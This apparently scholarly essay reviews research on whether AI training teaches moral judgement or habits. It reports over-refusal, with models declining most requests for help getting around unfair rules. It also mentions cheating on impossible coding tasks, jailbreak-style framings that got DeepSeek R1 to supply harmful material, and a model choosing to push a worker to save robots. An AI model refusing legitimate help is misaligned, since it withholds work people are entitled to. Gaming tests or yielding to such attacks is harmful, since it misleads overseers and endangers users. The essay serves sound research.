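If models have a general representation of good conduct, training them in one kind of good conduct should improve other kinds. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this at OpenAI by replacing 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about risk. Compared with a model given the same amount of ordinary training, this model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment and benefit to users, and significantly worse on three. Its scores across all 53 were 9.1 percentage points higher on average.

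In another version, the added conversations were only about health. That model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40%. To check whether the conversations alone could explain such gains, the researchers trained a model on the original mix of subjects but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. That model did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests compared, so the gains depended on what the grader rewarded.

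The health training is not quite the reverse of the insecure-code experiment, because it rewarded beneficial behaviour generally within one subject, whereas insecure code is one specific kind of bad behaviour. The model trained on all subjects also improved on a science exam, from 71.5% to 76.2%, and on software tasks, so some of its other gains may come from greater care or competence. It also refused more often, but it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the comparison included only prompts that both models had answered.

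Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, used much narrower data. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had been trained only to be helpful and gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. They trained copies of it on 500 safety examples, all about either harassment or illegal acts, mixed with 500 ordinary examples. Even the least improved copy gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often across many kinds of request. A general habit of refusing anything that sounds bad could produce most of that improvement.

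Their other result is harder to explain by refusals. Another model rewrote the safety answers to follow one of four ethical outlooks. Copies trained on answers that judged acts by their consequences became more likely to agree with utilitarian statements and less likely to agree with statements about moral duty. Training on answers based on duty had the opposite effect. From these narrow examples, the copies learned something about an ethical outlook, or at least its vocabulary.

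Favourable text about AI can also have broad effects. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some models, about 1% of the training text came from added documents that described AI systems behaving well or badly in high-stakes situations. The models then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in a range of scenarios, only some of which the added documents covered.

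| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered | Misaligned choices, scenarios not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |

Only the good examples carried over to new scenarios, perhaps because ordinary web text already contains plenty of stories about dangerous AI. The effect also persisted after both models received the same post-training. When both were instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But all the scenarios were about AI safety, so the model may have learned that AI systems in such stories make the safe choice, which is much narrower than learning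 how to treat people well.

### Harm or disapproval

The experiments still support part of the original inference. Models connect kinds of conduct that their new training never connected, and these connections affect their behavior. But how far the trained behavior spreads depends on the model, the format of the data and how closely a question resembles the training examples, so models probably don't have a single general switch between good and bad.

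It is also unclear whether the connections are based on harm. Li and colleagues used a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on it also causes emergent misalignment, and in Qwen the resulting direction had a similarity of 0.80 to the direction from bad medical advice. Liking out-of-tune recorder solos harms nobody, so the two datasets may be connected because most people would disapprove of the answers, or just because a good assistant wouldn't give them.

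Wang and colleagues found, however, that training on subtly wrong advice, which sounds competent, caused slightly more misalignment than training on absurdly wrong advice. If models were responding only to how objectionable an answer sounds, the absurd advice should have had the larger effect. But the difference was small, and the scoring set aside some absurd answers as satire.

Researchers could separate the effects of harm from those of disapproval by training copies of one model on different kinds of advice, all in the same format. One copy would learn harmful advice that people condemn, such as telling a diabetic to skip insulin. Another would learn harmful advice that people welcome, such as warmly encouraging someone to put their savings into a café that the figures show will fail. A third would learn harmless but unpopular tastes. The test questions would cover other subjects and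 differ from all three training sets by similar amounts.

If the copy trained on welcome but harmful advice began to neglect people's safety elsewhere, while the copy trained on odd tastes did not, that would be strong evidence that models connect acts by the harm they do. If the effects of training on odd tastes spread and those of training on welcome advice didn't, disapproval would be the better explanation. Each harmful dataset would also need a version in which users ask for examples of bad advice, to check that the effect depends on betraying someone's trust and not just on repeating harmful text.

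## Whether feedback teaches moral judgement or habits of response

The narrow-training experiments show that good or bad conduct can spread from one subject to another, but not what a model does when two kinds of good conduct conflict, as they do in many moral questions. A nurse, for example, may have to choose between keeping a patient's secret and warning the patient's family. A person with moral judgement works out which consideration matters more in this case, while someone with only good habits does what usually works in similar-looking cases and goes wrong when this one differs in a way that matters.

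### The argument that alignment is shallow

The philosopher Raphaël Millière argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) that preference training gives models only habits. Developers usually want answers to be helpful, honest and harmless, and most requests allow all three. But people can word a request for dangerous material so that refusing it seems unhelpful or even cruel, perhaps by claiming a worthy purpose or an emergency. Millière thinks such attacks work because training has given the model a tendency to help and a tendency to avoid harm but no way of deciding between them, so the answer depends on which tendency the wording triggers more strongly.

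Con artists exploit the same kind of conflict in people. A caller might claim to be a colleague locked out of a system just before a deadline, so that an employee has to choose between helping and protecting the company's files. Hurried or tired employees often give in. An employee with time to think can ask what would happen if the caller were lying, or whether there is a safer way to help. Millière argues that this ability to deliberate makes people harder to manipulate, and that preference training gives models nothing like it.

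Millière calls the training shallow partly because it leaves harmful abilities in place and only makes them harder to reach. Studies cited in the paper found that feedback mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, and that a little further training, sometimes on harmless examples, can bring the harmful behaviour back. The training is also shallow because it teaches responses to particular kinds of prompt. A model that has learned not to give instructions for one weapon will probably refuse to give them for a similar weapon, but may not refuse when the request comes in an unfamiliar setting. Developers therefore end up blocking each attack after somebody discovers it.

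Millière tried several attacks on DeepSeek R1, and the results suggest that this objection also applies to reasoning models, which write out considerations before they reply. In some cases the model mentioned a safety concern in its reasoning but supplied the harmful material anyway. In others it refused in its final answer, but its visible reasoning already contained what it was refusing to provide. Millière concludes that a model capable of real deliberation would have to detect conflicts between norms, judge how much each norm matters in the circumstances, settle the conflict on principle, and act on the result.

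These attacks show that a model's deliberation can fail, but not that the model can't deliberate. People fall for con artists too, and Millière did not compare people and models on the same attacks. R1 is also an early reasoning model, from January 2025. The claim that training generalises only to similar prompts looks too strong too. When Del Pinal and colleagues trained a model on safety examples about harassment or illegal acts alone, it gave far fewer harmful answers of many other kinds. But a habit of refusing can be very broad, so this result doesn't show that the model deliberates.

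### Performance, competence and the facsimile problem

To tell judgement from habit, researchers need tests on which the two would produce different results. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas, Bridgers and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. For example, a model might advise against lying to a dying patient because of what the lie would do to the patient, or because that is the usual advice in advice columns.

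*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model answering a moral question may be reasoning about it or reproducing patterns from its training data, and that the answer alone doesn't show which. Haas and colleagues call this the "facsimile problem". Well-known dilemmas are little help in telling the two apart, because the training text contains both the dilemmas and a great deal of commentary on them.

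UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news service, describes the tests the paper proposes and includes comments from Joshua May, one of the paper's authors. The first test uses newly written cases that superficially resemble something else. One of the paper's examples involves artificial insemination that makes a father his own child's half-brother, as would happen if his own father donated the sperm. A model that judges by resemblance might condemn this as incest, although nobody has sex with a relative.

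Researchers should also present the same case in different words and formats. Models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they chose from a list or wrote a short reply. Oh and Demberg found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025) that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's judgement.

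Finally, researchers should change one detail of a case at a time. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should change its answer when the party is added but not when Monday becomes Tuesday. Cultures still disagree about which considerations matter, and the authors suggest that an international effort may have to develop tests for different cultures.

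May doubts that current systems have moral competence. If a model passed all these tests, its answers would depend on the right considerations, at least in the range of cases tested. That would meet the paper's definition, but it wouldn't show that the model cares about anyone or would act on its own advice.

Most research doesn't test for competence in this sense. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models. The great majority used scenarios that already highlighted whatever was morally relevant, and many focused on whether the model reached the expected verdict.

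### Evidence that models reason well

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University whose group has run many of the recent experiments, is more optimistic. He argues in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that the best models already reason well about individual cases, and that some poor scores result more from the tests than from the models.

The main example is *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark for which philosophers wrote detailed criteria for analysing 1,000 moral cases. The best models' analyses met about 60–70% of the criteria, weighted by importance. But the philosophers hadn't written analyses themselves, so nobody knew what a philosopher would have scored. For *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), Lazar's group had models write criteria, as the philosophers had. Under the same scoring method, the models scored up to 89%. Their criteria were also less ambiguous than the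 philosophers'. When the researchers removed the ambiguities from the philosophers' criteria, the models' original analyses scored significantly higher.

RIET Lab, another research group, reports a similar result from a small test of whether models can apply a given moral principle to a case. Twelve leading models scored poorly, but follow-up experiments suggested that much of the shortfall came from the required output format and the task's framing.

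The 89% figure is good evidence that models can list the considerations philosophers think relevant, but weaker evidence that they can decide between them when they conflict, since a list can include both sides without settling the conflict. The cases also came from existing collections, so the facsimile problem applies to them.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), also from Lazar's group, tests whether models can still find the morally relevant features of a case amid distracting material. The researchers generated over 4,000 short cases, covering different moral concerns in settings from close relationships to public life, and kept 1,000. Models listed the morally relevant features of each case, then listed them again after the researchers added irrelevant detail, a surrounding chat transcript or a deliberate diversion. The lists changed little, except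 those from a very small model with half a billion parameters. In an earlier experiment with only twelve cases, irrelevant detail had lowered the models' performance relative to people's.

The method does not use one model to judge whether another model's list is correct, because that would assume the judging model has the ability being tested. But a model could overlook the same consideration every time and still get a perfect score for stability. Lazar also points out that whoever summarises a real situation in a few hundred words has already picked out most of what matters.

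These results concern what Lazar calls analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons. Practical competence is the ability to act on them, and a model could have either without the other. Millière's last requirement, that a model act on the result of its deliberation, concerns practical competence.

### Refusing to help people around bad rules

The gap between the two kinds of competence is clearest in refusals. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, wrote 1,290 requests for help getting around a rule. In most, the rule didn't deserve obedience, for instance because whoever imposed it had no right to, or because a landlord was using it to exclude families with children. In the control cases the rule was fair and the model had good reason to refuse.

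Eighteen model versions from seven families failed to help with 75.4% of the requests involving bad rules. This figure includes replies that offered sympathy or general information but not the help the user wanted. The models still failed to help with 59.6% of the requests that did not call for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself.

In the cases without dangerous knowledge, the models helped with about 40% of requests involving bad rules and about 7% of those involving fair ones. But in many refusals, they also discussed what was wrong with the rule. An automated judge put the share at 56.5%, although human checks showed that it overcounted. Like the harmful requests that models accepted in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, these replies show that information about a case does not always determine what a model does.

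A refusal of this kind need not be a mistake, because the model has only the user's account, and a developer might reasonably prefer it to be cautious about any rule-breaking. But the large differences between models suggest that developers' choices matter. Versions of GPT-5.4 helped with only 8–11% of requests involving bad rules. Grok 4 helped with 58%, but it also helped with a third of requests to get around fair rules, so it was more permissive but not much better at telling bad rules from fair ones. Claude and Gemini were better at this than either. Lazar suspects that OpenAI's written guidelines for its models cause much of the GPT models' rigidity. If so, the habit comes from what the company rewards, and different feedback could teach a better one.

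### Following an order of priorities

Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *CORDA*, tested whether models can change their moral priorities on request. They gave ten small and medium-sized chatbots 90 dilemmas, first without guidance and then with an order of priorities to follow, such as minimising harm to humans first, then to animals, then to robots. The chatbots chose the wrong action under the given order both before and after they were told to follow it in 14.0% to 27.4% of combinations of dilemma and priority order, depending on the model.

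The models resisted more as the required act became more direct. All ten usually chose to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five. When saving the five meant pushing someone off a footbridge, nine of the ten usually chose to do nothing, even when their instructions required the push. Most also refused to kill a healthy patient for organs that would save five others.

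Singh and colleagues attribute this to feedback that rewards models for avoiding anything that resembles harm. But many people would be glad that a chatbot would refuse an instruction to kill a patient, and people also find pushing worse than pulling a lever. The training text contains decades of argument about these cases, so the models could have learned the pattern before any feedback. Singh and colleagues didn't test base models, but they cite a 2025 study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder as evidence that training models to be chatbots can produce omission bias, a tendency to judge harmful inaction less severely than equally harmful action.

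Some of the failures are harder to defend as good judgement. In one dilemma, a fire threatens four prototype robots, and the only way to save them is to push a maintenance worker off a ledge. The instructions gave priority to preventing harm to humans. Command-R 7B chose to push the worker and justified this in the instructions' own terms, saying that the robots could help to rescue people in future. But this was one of the smaller models, and the error may reflect weak reasoning in general.

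### Questions on which people disagree

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers first had a model reword the posts so that the models being tested would be less likely to recognise them. For each dilemma, they collected as many judgements from a model as there were from people, and measured the difference between the shares of model and human judgements that found the behaviour acceptable.

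The models' verdicts were close to people's when nearly everyone agreed. On the most divisive dilemmas, GPT models differed from people by an average of about 34 percentage points. If people split evenly, a model that gave the same verdict 84% of the time would differ by that much. The models also justified their verdicts with a narrower range of values. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people, and autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions.

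This is weak evidence of habit, because a thoughtful adviser would also tend to give the same verdict on a dilemma each time and draw on fewer values than a crowd of strangers. It is better evidence about how feedback affects disagreement. We would expect these one-sided verdicts if reinforcement learning had amplified the majority in a split vote among raters, as in the example of the two-day fast, but the study didn't compare models before and after feedback. The models' narrow range of values is at least partly a default, because their judgements moved much closer to people's when Russo and colleagues put typical human values for a topic into the prompt.

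### Whether a model's values fit together

A model could give a sensible answer to every question and still have no consistent set of values behind its answers. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, looked for such a set in 16 model versions, including one base model. They built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement ordered from least to most desirable. In an invented example, the bottom rung is a town clinic that opens one morning a month, and the top rung is an excellent clinic that never closes. They then asked each model to choose between every rung and 30 unrelated statements, such as winning a chess prize.

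A model that prefers the mediocre clinic to the chess prize should also prefer the excellent one. So for any given alternative, the rate at which the model chooses the clinic should never fall as the clinic improves. The score is the percentage of these seven-point curves that never fall, which means that a higher score indicates more coherence. (Lazar's essay describes the score as the share of violations, but the definition and results in the paper run the other way.)

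When models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. Yet on average only 59.5% of their curves never fell. The comparison between the base model GLM-4.5 and its post-trained version is the most relevant to feedback:

| GLM-4.5 | Curves that never fall | Curves with a statistically clear trend |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.1% | 87.4% |
| Post-trained, reasoning off | 79.5% | 79.1% |
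| Post-trained, reasoning on | 70.7% | 75.8% |

The first column suggests that post-training created most of the coherence, but the second suggests otherwise. A curve that stays at 100% on all seven rungs passes the strict test, but one that climbs from 40% to 70% with one tiny dip fails. Ajayi and colleagues scored the base model from the probabilities it assigned to each answer, which reveal tiny dips. They scored the other models from repeated choices at a setting that removes most randomness, and those models usually chose the same way each time. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, for example, had the best strict score, 80.1%, but the lowest share of curves with a clear trend, 58.0%, and its average curve was notably flat.

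The jump from 10.1% to 79.5% therefore overstates, by an unknown amount, how much post-training improved coherence. The base model's choices already tended to follow the ladders. Post-training seems to have made the choices more decisive, and a decisive model can pass the test by ignoring differences between rungs.

Results also varied by subject: with reasoning off, the average strict score was 68% on ladders about life and species but only 38% on personal freedom and 40% on religion. Lazar suggests that the character post-training selects has coherent values only on subjects close to its training. On more distant subjects, the model would fall back on the base model's jumble of characters. This would be a problem for the persona view, whose supporters expect a character to generalise well to unfamiliar situations.

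Lazar's group has not yet tested this hypothesis, and the evidence for it is thin. One ladder was about religion, three were about personal freedom and four were about life and species. Outsiders also don't know which subjects the developers' training data cover. The paper offers another explanation, that people disagree more about religion and freedom than about saving species, and the models reproduce the contradictions in what people write. To compare the two explanations, researchers could break down the base model's results by subject. If the base model is also least coherent on religion and freedom, post-training is not needed to explain the pattern.

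### What each kind of training seems to add

Next-token prediction probably supplies most of the knowledge used in moral reasoning. Base models already have internal directions for several moral concerns, and GLM-4.5's base version usually responded to the ladders in the right direction. But prediction doesn't give models a settled moral view, because it also teaches them to argue from whichever outlook the prompt suggests, as in moral mimicry.

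Feedback seems to make certain responses dominant. This would explain the firm verdicts on questions that divide people, the reluctance to help with any rule-breaking, and perhaps the preference for inaction. Most of this is inferred from finished chatbots, because the studies of refusals, priorities and divisive dilemmas did not follow a model through its training.

Turning reasoning on raised the strict coherence score by 17 to 33 percentage points in three sizes of GPT-5.4, but by only 4 points in Claude Opus 4.6, and it lowered the score in GLM-4.5. It made no difference to blind refusal in the full-sized GPT-5.4, which helped with about 10% of requests involving bad rules with reasoning on or off. Extra reasoning may therefore help a model compare options without changing its habit of refusing. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of training a model to reason, because a model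 with reasoning turned off has still had that training.

The most useful missing study would follow one open model from its base version through training on demonstrations, preference training and reinforcement learning for reasoning, as Yang and colleagues did for the first stages when they studied sycophancy. The researchers would give every version the same tests and score them the same way. Because base models don't reliably answer questions, the researchers would have to show every version the same few sample conversations first, then compare the probabilities it assigns to helpful and unhelpful replies.

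*Blind Refusal* found that the finished models helped with 24.6% of requests to get around bad rules and 4.2% of requests to get around fair ones. Whether post-training taught them this distinction depends on how their base versions would have responded. If the base versions would have helped with, say, 90% and 55%, then prediction had already taught the models to treat the two kinds of rule differently, and post-training only made them more reluctant to help with either. If the base versions would have helped with 90% of both, then the models learned the distinction during post-training.
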